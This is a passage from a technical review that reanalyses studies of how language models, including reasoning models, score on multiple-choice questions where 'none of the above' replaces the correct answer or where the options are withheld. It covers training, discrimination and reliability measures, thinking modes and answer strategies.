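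Models' bias toward or against "none of the above" (NOTA) can also change with the task. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent models on problems such as pairing people so that nobody wants to swap partners. Some of these problems have no solution. When the models picked from a list of proposed solutions, no model chose NOTA when a valid solution was listed, and all chose it too rarely when there wasn't one. When they had to produce a solution themselves or say that none existed, they said none existed too often.

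### Training a model to choose NOTA

Tam and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training Llama 3 8B. They took 4,650 questions from MMLU's training set and made three versions of each: the original, one with NOTA as the correct answer, and one with NOTA as a distractor. The model wrote eight step-by-step answers to each version, and they kept the questions that produced both right and wrong answers.

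They then tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a correct answer, and direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of answers to make the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. They also fine-tuned a comparison model from the same base on questions without NOTA, so any difference should come from the NOTA questions rather than extra practice.

| Test and condition | No NOTA training | Supervised | Preference |
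|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, NOTA as key | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU, NOTA as distractor | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| MMLU, mean of the two NOTA conditions | 46.3 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| GPQA, original | 31.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| GPQA, NOTA as key | 18.2 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, NOTA as distractor | 39.0 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| GPQA, mean of the two NOTA conditions | 28.6 | 29.6 | 34.5 |

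(The supervised mean for GPQA is recalculated from the two rows above it; the published table has 31.6. The paper's text also gives 52.3 percent as the supervised score with NOTA as key, but that is the mean.)

Preference training cut the MMLU gap with "none of the above" (NOTA) as the right answer from 34.7 points to 5.9, while the original score barely moved. The model didn't learn more about the subjects, so most of its gap had little to do with missing knowledge. But training also lowered the score by 9.4 points when NOTA was a wrong option, because the model now sometimes chose it over the right answer.

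The mean of the two NOTA conditions, which reflects both changes, rose by 9.9 points. It isn't a perfect measure of ability either, because a program that always chose NOTA would score 100 percent in one condition and 0 in the other. Its mean would be 50, which is higher than the untrained model's 46.3.

A better comparison is with a model that learned only to switch to NOTA at random. To raise its NOTA-keyed score from 28.5 to 57.7 percent, it would have to switch on 41 percent of the questions where it had chosen something else. Switching at the same rate when NOTA is a distractor would cut its score there from 64.1 to 38 percent. The trained model scored 54.7 percent, so it switched mostly on the right questions. It could already detect, to some extent, when the answer was missing, and the training got it to act on that. It is unclear whether the training also improved its detection, because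 a model that is less confident in its choice when the correct answer is missing would show the same pattern if it only started choosing NOTA at a lower level of doubt.

The same calculation gives a very different result for GPQA. Random switching that raised the NOTA-keyed score from 18.2 to 38.9 percent would cut the distractor score from 39.0 to 29.1, close to the trained model's actual score of 30.0. So the habit of choosing NOTA transferred to GPQA, but almost none of the judgement about when to choose it did. This is unsurprising, since the model scored only slightly above guessing on the original GPQA questions and had little knowledge to judge with. Tam and colleagues overstate the GPQA result when they present it as an improvement that generalizes.

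The training set probably encouraged the habit. Before any questions were dropped, NOTA was correct half the time it appeared, so a model that learned this rate would be right to choose it more often on similar tests.

### Discrimination and reliability

Tam and colleagues also asked whether replacing an option with NOTA spoils MMLU as a test, using two measures from educational testing. The discrimination index shows how well a single question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

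D = (U − L) ÷ N

The discrimination index, D, is (U − L)/N, where U and L are the numbers of correct answers from the top 27 percent and the bottom 27 percent of test-takers, and N is the size of each group. If all eight models in the top group get a question right and two of the eight in the bottom group do, D is 0.75. Tam and colleagues treat values above 0.20 as acceptable. When "none of the above" was the correct answer, the average D rose in every area, for example from 0.374 to 0.469 in science and mathematics and from 0.305 to 0.350 in the humanities.

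Some increase in the discrimination index (D) is expected, because a question that nearly every model gets right can't separate stronger models from weaker ones. A higher D also doesn't show that the top group reasons better, since D would rise in the same way if that group were simply more willing to choose NOTA.

The second measure, KR-20, describes how consistently the questions rank the test-takers:

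KR-20 = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) ÷ σ²)

Here k is the number of questions, p is the share of test-takers who get a given question right, and σ² is the variance of their total scores. If answers to different questions were unrelated, σ² would equal the sum of p(1 − p) over all the questions, and KR-20 would be about zero. On a 100-question test where half the test-takers get each question right, that sum is 25. If total scores have a standard deviation of 20 questions, σ² is 400 and KR-20 is 0.95.

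Average KR-20 was 0.95 to 0.97 on the original questions and 0.93 to 0.96 when NOTA was the correct answer. Only the humanities showed a statistically significant fall. Tam and colleagues take this to mean that the altered test remains sound. The test is consistent, but a steady tendency to avoid NOTA would also raise KR-20, because it affects every question with NOTA as the correct answer in the same way. Almost any long test would get a high value with test-takers whose original scores range from 25 to 93 percent.

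## Models trained to reason compared with models prompted to reason

Only one of the 28 models that Tam and colleagues prompted to think step by step was a reasoning model. Two other experiments from early 2025 tested stronger reasoning models on questions whose correct answer was "none of the above", and these models lost less accuracy than most of the others. Their training to reason may explain this, but they also differ from the other models in age, base model and training data, and comparisons that hold some of these differences fixed give mixed results.

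### Reasoning models and direct answers

*None of the Others* replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 13,346 MMLU questions. The prompt contained no worked examples, asked only for the letter, and began the model's reply with "Letter of the correct answer:", so most of the 16 models answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's o3-mini reasons before it replies regardless of the prompt, and DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, normally does the same.

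These are some of the results on the English questions.

| Model | Reasoning model | Original | NOTA-keyed | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | yes | 72 | 60 | 12 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini | yes | 89 | 65 | 24 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | no | 84 | 58 | 26 | 1.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 86 | 40 | 46 | 2.22 |
| Llama-3-70B | no | 78 | 30 | 48 | 2.11 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | no | 73 | 16 | 57 | 2.65 |
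| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no | 66 | 9 | 57 | 2.98 |

Across all 16 models, average accuracy fell from 66 to 30 percent. The two reasoning models had the highest scores on the altered questions, but GPT-4o came close without writing any steps. Its accuracy fell 2 points more than o3-mini's, though its drop was slightly smaller in log-odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started from about the same score as GPT-4o and lost 20 points more than it did. Neither is a reasoning model, so something other than training in long reasoning can change the size of the drop by 20 points. It may be how readily a model picks "none of the above."

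o3-mini lost much more in some subjects than in others. The next table gives its chance-corrected scores, where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is perfect. The Spanish exam is the study's second test and has 1,003 university-entrance questions that had never been public. The scores shown for it are from the English translation.

| Subject | Original | NOTA-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, high school mathematics | 0.99 | 0.96 |
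| MMLU, computer security | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Spanish exam, mathematics | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spanish exam, psychology | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Spanish exam, literature | 0.65 | 0.05 |

o3-mini lost almost no accuracy on questions with a result to work out, but in literature it did little better than blind guessing. We'd expect this pattern if trained reasoning helps in the same way as prompted reasoning, by producing an answer before the model compares the options.

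Flaws in the test probably explain some of the loss in the other subjects. The study's filter dropped questions that already had options such as "All of the above", but it didn't look for single-best-answer questions. On those, a model can reason well and still lose a mark for picking a defensible second-best answer. The filter kept 95 percent of MMLU, whereas only about 60 percent of a typical subject passed Tam and colleagues' rules.

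On the English MMLU, DeepSeek-R1-70B lost 17 percent of its original score when the right answers were removed, the smallest percentage of any model. *None of the Others* concludes that it reasons better than some models with higher original scores, but its scores by subject cast doubt on that conclusion. In elementary mathematics, it got about 41 percent of the original questions right and about 73 percent after the right answers were removed. Removing the right answers shouldn't make arithmetic easier, and Llama-3-70B, its nearest relative in the study, got 74 percent of the original questions right. On the Spanish exam, DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 77 percent in Spanish but 60 percent on English translations of the same questions, while no other model's two scores differed by more than 4 points.

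DeepSeek-R1-70B's scores on the original English questions are therefore probably too low, which makes its drop on the altered questions look too small. The fixed opening of the reply may have cut off its reasoning, or it may have written a number where the marking program expected a letter, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports Gemma 3 models doing. On the Spanish version of MMLU, DeepSeek-R1-70B lost 28 points, compared with 12 on the English version. Its 60 percent on the altered English questions is still twice Llama-3-70B's score, but that could also be because it chooses NOTA more readily.

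### Size, starting score and memorization

Bigger models didn't reliably lose less. Mixtral-8x22B lost 57 points on English MMLU, and the much smaller Mistral 7B from the same company lost 41. Newer models tended to lose less than older ones, regardless of size.

Models with higher original scores tended to lose a smaller percentage of their score. The correlation was between −0.47 and −0.78 across the two tests and two languages, and the weakest value, for English MMLU, was not statistically significant. This result depends on measuring losses as percentages, because a weak model that avoids NOTA loses nearly its whole score, which may be only 30 points. When losses on English MMLU are measured in points, the correlation is +0.24, so stronger models lost slightly more, if anything.

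The private exam was meant to show whether memorization matters. A model can't have memorized unpublished questions, so its score should fall less than on MMLU when the correct answer is removed from the options. In English, the average loss was 36 points on MMLU (57 percent of the original score) and 32 points on the private exam (50 percent). *None of the Others* takes the difference as a sign of contamination. But the two tests cover different subjects at different levels, and some of the private questions have three options instead of four, so a 4-point gap is weak evidence.

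Comparing languages is cleaner, because the questions stay the same. On MMLU, the average loss was 57 percent in the original English and 58 percent in Spanish, and on the private exam it was 50 percent in both. If memory were the main cause, models should have lost less on the translations, which they are less likely to have seen. The results contradict the claim in the study's discussion that models lose more on the original versions.

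A year later, the same researchers were more cautious in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026). They note that models did slightly better on the private exam than on MMLU, and conclude that question difficulty matters more than exposure to the questions. They now call the effect of contamination partial and the differences between languages minimal. They still think that training explains more than size does, and that reasoning models lose substantially less.

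Neither version answers the question about prompting. The 2025 paper mentions CoT prompts only as something that might change the results.

### Reasoning models and prompted models

Bedi and colleagues gave all six models the same CoT prompt, so DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini differed from the other four in training but not in instructions. The questions were also better, because a clinician had confirmed that NOTA was the right answer to each of the 68.

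| Model | Original, out of 68 | NOTA-keyed, out of 68 | Gap in points | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 | 2.7 to 18.9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 | 10.8 to 29.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 | 17.6 to 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 | 24.3 to 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 | 28.4 to 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 | 27.0 to 51.4 |

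On average, the two reasoning models lost 12.5 points and the other four lost 33.8. The intervals are only a rough guide because they seem to be based on 74 questions instead of 68.

Three of the model names may be in the wrong rows of the table. The paper's text gives a loss of 18 questions for GPT-4o, 23 for Claude and 25 for Gemini, but the table gives 25, 18 and 23. A press summary, Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, also gives 18 for ChatGPT. The table lists models by number, in order of loss, so someone may have sorted the rows and then renumbered them. If so, the third row is GPT-4o, the fourth Claude and the fifth Gemini. This would fit *None of the Others*, where GPT-4o lost much less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures for the reasoning models are the same either way.

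DeepSeek-R1 and the model in the fourth row of the table both got 63 of the original questions right, but on the altered ones DeepSeek-R1 got 57 and the other model got 40. Because their starting scores were equal, the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The difference of 17 questions out of 68 is too large to put down to chance.

The case for o3-mini is weaker. It lost 7 fewer questions than the best ordinary model, which could be chance. Its mistakes rose from 3 to 14, nearly five times as many, while Llama's rose from 13 to 39, three times as many. In log-odds, the two models' gaps are almost identical. A ratio based on three mistakes is unreliable, but o3-mini's advantage does depend on measuring the gap in points.

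Model age doesn't explain the whole difference between the two groups, because Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared within about two months of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Training data is harder to rule out. Tam and colleagues removed most of a small Llama model's gap just by training it on questions with NOTA among the options. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, so a reasoning model would learn to choose NOTA if it was sometimes the correct answer in training. Developers rarely publish their training questions, so we can't check.

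### A model and its close relative

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it came from removes some of these differences. The R1-distilled models in WiCkeD had small gaps with CoT, but the paper's tables are too doubtful to compare them reliably with related models. DeepSeek built both R1 and its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, on the same base model, so they are another pair to compare.

In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on finance exam questions in English and Chinese. In one version, they removed a fact needed to answer the question, such as which accounting standard applies. In a second version, they also replaced the expected answer with "none of the above".

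| Model and language | Fact removed | Fact removed, NOTA-keyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 86.3 | 56.9 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 72.8 | 66.9 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Chinese | 80.0 | 36.2 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 77.5 | 73.3 | 4.2 |

In both languages, R1 scored lower than V3 before the replacement and higher after it, so R1's loss is smaller on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. This looks like strong evidence that training models to reason helps.

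The loss in this table is not a gap in the usual sense, because the questions leave out a needed fact and so no option is justified in either version. A model that picks the expected answer in the first version gets credit for a lucky assumption. R1's lower starting score might even be a sign of caution.

The published scores also have problems. Three of the five reasoning models in the study have the same score in both versions, to two decimal places, in both languages. GPT-5.1-mini's overall score on the original Chinese questions is 80.8 percent, but it scored below 68 percent on four of the five topics and 84.9 percent on the fifth. The average could be that high only if almost all the questions came from the fifth topic.

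Dai and colleagues also checked whether the models' explanations identified the missing fact. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose "none of the above" (NOTA) on 89.1 percent of the English questions, but only 20.7 percent of its explanations identified the fact. Fin-R1-7B, a small reasoning model for finance, chose NOTA slightly less often but identified the fact about twice as often, in 42.5 percent of its explanations. A model can score high on questions where NOTA is correct by treating it as the safe choice, and reasoning models do this too.

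### The same model with thinking on and off

Many models released since 2025 can answer with or without long reasoning. Running one model both ways holds its weights and training data fixed, so it is a much better test than comparing two models. Nobody seems to have published the ideal experiment, which would run a strong recent model both ways on ordinary questions and on versions of the same questions whose correct answer is "none of the above."

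The nearest substitute, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), used typing errors. It tested GPT-5.4 with and without thinking on samples of 100 questions, some of them grade-school mathematics problems. Both settings scored around 91 percent on clean text. With keyboard errors added, GPT-5.4 with thinking lost 14.7 points on average, the largest loss of any frontier set-up tested, so thinking widened the gap between clean and altered text. Unlike NOTA, typing errors damage the question itself, and a misread number early in a long calculation may spoil every later step. The samples are also small.

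*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading detail to questions from a graduate economics exam. It compared different models rather than switching thinking on and off in the same model. Models that reason by default had higher scores, but the misleading detail lowered their scores about as much as it lowered the others'. Models with no reasoning mode lost 2.6 points more (standard error 3.0, 95 percent interval from about 3 points less to 8.5 points more). The results therefore don't show that reasoning protects against misleading details, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit.

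Stronger reasoning models seem to cope better with rewritten competition mathematics. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from the AIME, a US mathematics contest with whole-number answers rather than multiple-choice options. Frontier models were mostly unaffected, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average. All of them had learned to reason at length, so training a model to do this doesn't guarantee robustness.

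*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared models with thinking on and off on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test, but had no harder variant. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. With thinking on, GPT-5 correctly answered 38 questions it had previously missed and missed 3 it had previously got right. Claude's accuracy rose by 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions but only 0.2 on reading comprehension. The gains were small because accuracy was already high without thinking. On a separate test of 77 questions, GPT-5 got 93.5 percent right with thinking off and 98.7 percent with it on.

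A model may reason very little even with extended thinking on, so researchers who check only the setting can mistake a short response for a test of long reasoning. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on legal questions with direct answers, with extended thinking on, and with a step-by-step prompt. The model produced an average of 4 tokens when answering directly and 619 with the step-by-step prompt. With extended thinking on, it used 59 of the 2,000 tokens it was allowed. The same study ran GPT-5.6 through Amazon's cloud service, where reasoning can't be switched off.

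*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* points out that a fair comparison also requires both settings to produce readable answers at similar rates. Long reasoning can hit the token limit before it reaches an answer, and short answers can be in a form that the marking program doesn't recognize. Either problem would cause a difference in accuracy. In the pilot for *Turkish MMLU Pro*, which used strict marking, thinking raised accuracy in seven of ten comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

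### Models from late 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published NOTA test of GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the current Claude models. This section's two main studies measured losses in models that are now almost two years old, so applying those losses to current models would be guesswork. Several other tests come closer to a NOTA test of current models.

In the newest study, by Eltahir and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered directly and usually identified the questions with no right answer listed. On those questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model running at its lowest effort, chose a wrong option 44 percent of the time. Qwen2.5 7B, a far smaller model not trained to reason, did so 38 percent of the time, though it also chose "none" wrongly twice as often as gpt-oss-120b. So a model trained to reason has no obvious advantage when it isn't allowed to reason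 much. This is some evidence that any benefit comes from the reasoning itself rather than other effects of the training, but the comparison is between models from different companies.

On the real medical cases in *CLEAR*, GPT-5.2 chose NOTA only a little over half the time when it should have, but in *RealFin*, the "GPT-5.2 series" scored 73 percent on the NOTA-keyed English questions, down from 79. Both sets contain questions whose keyed answer is disputable, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model fails to detect that the correct answer is missing.

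Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, made "none of the above" (NOTA) the correct answer in a different way. Each of their questions gives a description of what one speaker believes, wants and feels, followed by four possible continuations of a conversation, one of which fits. They had GPT-4o rewrite the description to contradict the right continuation, so that none of the four fitted. The ranges below cover three kinds of conversation.

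| Model | Original questions | Description rewritten, NOTA correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 to 87 | 80 to 95 |
| GPT-5 | 15 to 17 | 61 to 90 |
| Mistral 24B | 5 to 8 | 97 to 99 |

Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from late 2025, could usually find the right continuation and tell when there wasn't one. But Mistral 24B had the best NOTA scores in the study and got almost none of the original questions right, so it is very unlikely to have rejected the continuations by understanding them.

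Recent models still lose a lot of accuracy on another harder variant, in which the answer options are withheld. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on medical exam questions in September 2026. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. But this result can't substitute for a NOTA test, because free-response questions remove lucky guesses and any help from seeing the answer, and they don't require the model to reject every option in a list.

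### Direct answers that involve reasoning

All these comparisons treat a direct answer as an answer without reasoning, which was a reasonable approximation in 2024. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on MMLU-Pro when it wrote out its steps, so there were many questions it could answer only that way.

Scores with thinking off have become a much worse approximation of what a model can do without reasoning. In tests by Eltahir and colleagues with thinking off, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 89.8 percent on a selection of MMLU-Pro questions and 88.7 percent on GPQA, while Gemini 3.6 Flash got 77.6 and 64.8 percent. The MMLU-Pro selection differs from the one used to test GPT-4o, but many MMLU-Pro questions require calculation, and a model can't answer all of them from memory. Either Gemini 3.8 Flash works out many of the answers internally, or the setting doesn't fully stop it from reasoning.

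In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and other researchers at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better base models are therefore better at answering directly, whatever their later training.

*Turkish MMLU Pro* has an example of the second problem. It asked GPT-6 Astra for a bare letter on 12,000 questions, but the model's software reported reasoning on 46 percent of them. The model answered 64.1 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 96.2 percent of the rest. This is probably because it reasoned when a question was hard, not because reasoning made it less accurate. Anyone who measured the effect of reasoning by comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that it lowers accuracy.

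Unwritten reasoning changes the meaning of the share of the gap that CoT closes. Take two imaginary models.

| | Original, direct | Harder, direct | Original, CoT | Harder, CoT | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 85 | 45 | 90 | 70 | 50% |
| Newer model | 95 | 85 | 96 | 87 | 10% |

The newer model may already reason in the condition that was meant to exclude reasoning. Suppose that, on the question about whole numbers from 25 to 100, it reaches 76 internally, finds that 76 isn't listed and chooses NOTA, all before it writes its letter. Reasoning would then have closed most of its gap already, and the 10 percent would measure what writing the steps adds, not how much reasoning helps the newer model overall.

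For the same reason, a small gap when a recent model answers directly isn't evidence that the harder variant requires no reasoning. If CoT doesn't change the gap, the model may have reasoned equally well or equally badly with and without it. To tell these apart, researchers need questions that the model still fails when answering directly because they have more dependent steps than it can manage internally. They can find such questions by asking for an immediate answer without showing the options, and they can count the tokens each model used to confirm that it answered directly.

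## How models use the options while they reason, and tests that withhold them

A model that writes out its steps with the options in view can rule some out, test them one at a time, or correct a slip by choosing the nearest value. These methods all raise its score on the original test, but some stop working when "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces the correct option. Better reasoning can therefore leave the gap as wide as before. Raman and colleagues found that large models scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw no options.

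### Four routes to the same answer

The question about how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100 has the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. A model can reach 76 in at least four ways.

- It calculates first. 100 minus 25 is 75, and adding one gives 76.
- It eliminates. There are clearly more than 50 numbers in the range, so 22 and 23 are out, and it guesses between 75 and 76.
- It works backwards. Counting 75 numbers from 25 ends at 99, which is too soon. Counting 76 ends at 100, so 76 fits.
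- It takes the nearest value. It adds one for each end instead of one in total, gets 77, doesn't find it and settles for 76.

The routes give different results once NOTA replaces 76.

| Route | Original options | NOTA in place of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating first | 76, right | 76 is missing, so NOTA, right |
| Eliminating | 75 or 76, right half the time | 75 looks like the only one left, wrong |
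| Working backwards | 76 fits, right | 75, 22 and 23 all fail, so NOTA, right |
| Taking the nearest value | 76 is closest to 77, right | 75 is now closest to 77, wrong |

Working backwards from the options still works after the change because each option can be checked exactly. But on a question about the most likely diagnosis, several options may partly fit the symptoms, so checking them one by one becomes choosing the best one available.

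A simple model shows what this does to the gap. Let s be the share of questions that a model solves without help from the options, and r the share of the remaining questions that it gets right with their help. Suppose it always chooses NOTA when it has solved a question and its answer is missing, and never chooses NOTA otherwise. Then

original score = s + (1 − s) × r

NOTA-keyed score = s

gap = (1 − s) × r

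The next table uses invented numbers. In all three CoT rows, writing out the steps raises s from 40 to 60 percent.

| | s | r | Original | NOTA-keyed | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 40% | 30% | 58 | 40 | 18 | |
| CoT, options help as before | 60% | 30% | 72 | 60 | 12 | 33% |
| CoT, options help more | 60% | 45% | 78 | 60 | 18 | 0% |
| CoT, options help much more | 60% | 60% | 84 | 60 | 24 | −33% |

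In every CoT row, the model solves 20 percentage points more of the questions, but the gap shrinks, stays the same or grows depending on how much better the model gets at using the options. The improvement in solving is clear from the NOTA-keyed score but can't be seen from the share of the gap closed alone. Real models don't fit this pattern as neatly, since some calculate the answer correctly and still avoid NOTA.

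### Five ways to ask a question

Raman and colleagues measured how much the answer options help models, using questions from 15 tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. Their 2025 preprint covered 25 models. The 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, covers 27, from small open models to OpenAI's o3. They posed the questions in five formats.

| Format | First stage | Second stage |
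|---|---|---|
| Options first | Question and options, then reasoning and a letter | None |
| Free response | Question alone, then reasoning and an answer | None |
| Reason, then choose | Question alone, then reasoning | Options appear, and the model gives a letter at once |
| Reason twice | Question alone, then reasoning | Options appear, and the model reasons again before its letter |
| Reason twice, with NOTA | Question alone, then reasoning | As above, but NOTA has replaced the key on some questions |

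Not every question can go through all five. The researchers searched for phrases such as "which of the following" to drop MMLU questions that depend on their options, and they kept questions whose answers a program could check, such as numbers and formulas.

When models reasoned only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how well they answered without options, but the scores were much too high when large models saw the options first.

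Some of the 20-to-30-point lead is luck, because a model that can't solve a four-option question may still guess it. Raman and colleagues allow for this by running the usual correction for guessing in reverse:

expected score with options = 0.75 × free-response score + 25

A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly in free response should score 70 percent with four options if it guesses blindly on the rest. If it scores 85 percent, guessing accounts for 10 points of the 25-point gain, and the other 15 need another explanation. After this correction for guessing, most of the best open reasoning models still had a larger gain than any of the ordinary models.

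Part of the remaining difference may come from how answers were marked. The program printed in the paper for checking numerical answers rounds the answer key to as many decimal places as the model gave, then requires an exact match. If the key is 0.33 and the model answers 0.333, the program marks it wrong, although the same model could easily pick 0.33 from a list. It's unclear how often this happened.

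The researchers also tested whether models work out a wrong answer and then pick the option nearest to it. They took the questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them, and counted how often the correct option was the one closest to the model's wrong free-response answer. For reasoning models, this was about 23 percent of the time. The researchers call this behavior uncommon, but even that may overstate it. With four options, the correct one would be closest to an unrelated number about a quarter of the time by chance, so 23 percent is hardly evidence that the models do this at all. The figures for Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B were 86 percent and 59 percent, which chance doesn't explain.

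If reasoning models don't get their lead mainly from luck or from picking the nearest value, it most likely comes from reasoning with the options in view. To test this, Raman and colleagues compared two scores. The first was the model's score when it saw the options before reasoning. The second counted a question as right if the model got it right either in free response or when it reasoned before seeing the options and then chose a letter. The second score gives the model two attempts and allows for lucky guesses, near matches and slips in choosing the letter. The three largest ordinary models still scored higher when they saw the options first.

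Reasoning models are harder to test this way because most of them start reasoning again when the options appear. When they did, they scored higher than when they saw the options from the start, as we'd expect from a second round of thinking. Qwen3 models let the researcher switch thinking off for the second stage, and with it off, they gained more from seeing the options from the start than ordinary models did.

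### NOTA in the second stage

Most reasoning models scored 10 to 20 points lower when NOTA replaced some of the correct options in the second stage than when they could reason over the full list. This is surprising, because a model that has worked out its own answer before seeing any options should be able to notice that the answer is missing. Raman and colleagues make an exception for Microsoft's phi-4 models in their preprint, but the results for two of those models probably contain an error. The published figures for those two imply that NOTA was correct on about 99 percent of the questions counted, compared with nearly 40 percent for most other models.

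The paper gives more detail for DeepSeek-R1-70B. When the model chose NOTA, it was right 85 percent of the time (precision). When NOTA was correct, the model chose it 58 percent of the time (recall), and when another option was correct, it avoided NOTA 94 percent of the time. These figures imply that NOTA was the right answer to about 38 percent of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would look like this.

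| | Model chose NOTA | Model chose another option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTA correct | 220 | 160 | 380 |
| Another option correct | 37 | 583 | 620 |

The model made one of the two kinds of mistake on about 20 percent of the questions. It would have got some of those wrong anyway, so this is consistent with a loss of 10 to 20 points. Most of the loss comes from the 160 questions on which it failed to choose NOTA.

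Raman and colleagues cite the high precision as evidence that the model doesn't choose NOTA too readily. The conclusion is reasonable, but the 6 percent false-alarm rate is better evidence for it, because precision depends on how often NOTA is the correct answer. If NOTA had been correct on only 10 percent of the questions, the same behaviour would have given a precision of 52 percent.

Other models' figures vary a great deal.

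| Model | Chooses NOTA when it is correct | Chooses NOTA when another option is correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 44% | 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | 46% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 37% |

DeepSeek-R1-70B makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than Llama-3-70B, an ordinary model of the same family and size. But QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, chose "none of the above" about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Qwen2.5 72B did little better. It may have had trouble with the format, since it often chose the wrong letter even after giving a correct free-response answer.

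Raman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss may come from questions with a defensible second-best answer.

They also found that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor clue to its mistake. In the counting question, a teacher would take 75 to mean that the solver forgot to add one. A model that got 77 and found 76 missing from the options might also choose 75, after making the opposite mistake.

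### Options without a question

Models can sometimes rule out implausible options without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options and asked them to pick the right one by "any strategy necessary". They used 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without written reasoning, both when the question was removed and when it was included.

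The table gives the scores of six models that were shown only the answer options. All of them scored well above the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC.

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, CoT | MMLU, direct | MMLU, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
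| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning added 2.3 points on average here, and GPT-5 Mini gained the most. Reasoning significantly raised options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test. When the models also saw the question, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25, according to the paper's results (its introduction says 27). Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely raised its options-only score.

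So reasoning makes models only slightly better at answering from the options alone. This is consistent with the large benefit that reasoning models got from seeing the options in the other study, if they gain mainly by combining the options with the question. Working backwards and taking the nearest value both require the question as well as the options, so an options-only test can't detect them.

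Raman and colleagues also ran an options-only test. Most models beat guessing on many tests. Some ordinary models did worse than guessing, usually on sets of free-response questions that had options added later. Including "none of the above" (NOTA) as an option brought all the models closer to the guessing level, so it weakens the clues in the options.

#### What the models wrote

Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of options-only reasoning on ARC questions, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model, and identified five strategies. The models recalled facts about the options, discarded false ones, noticed patterns such as three options being non-renewable resources, guessed the missing question, or relied on shallow cues, such as choosing "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number.

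Shallow cues were a minority of the strategies models used. On ARC, a model that used one had about half the odds of being right, other things being equal. On MMLU, no strategy significantly predicted success or failure.

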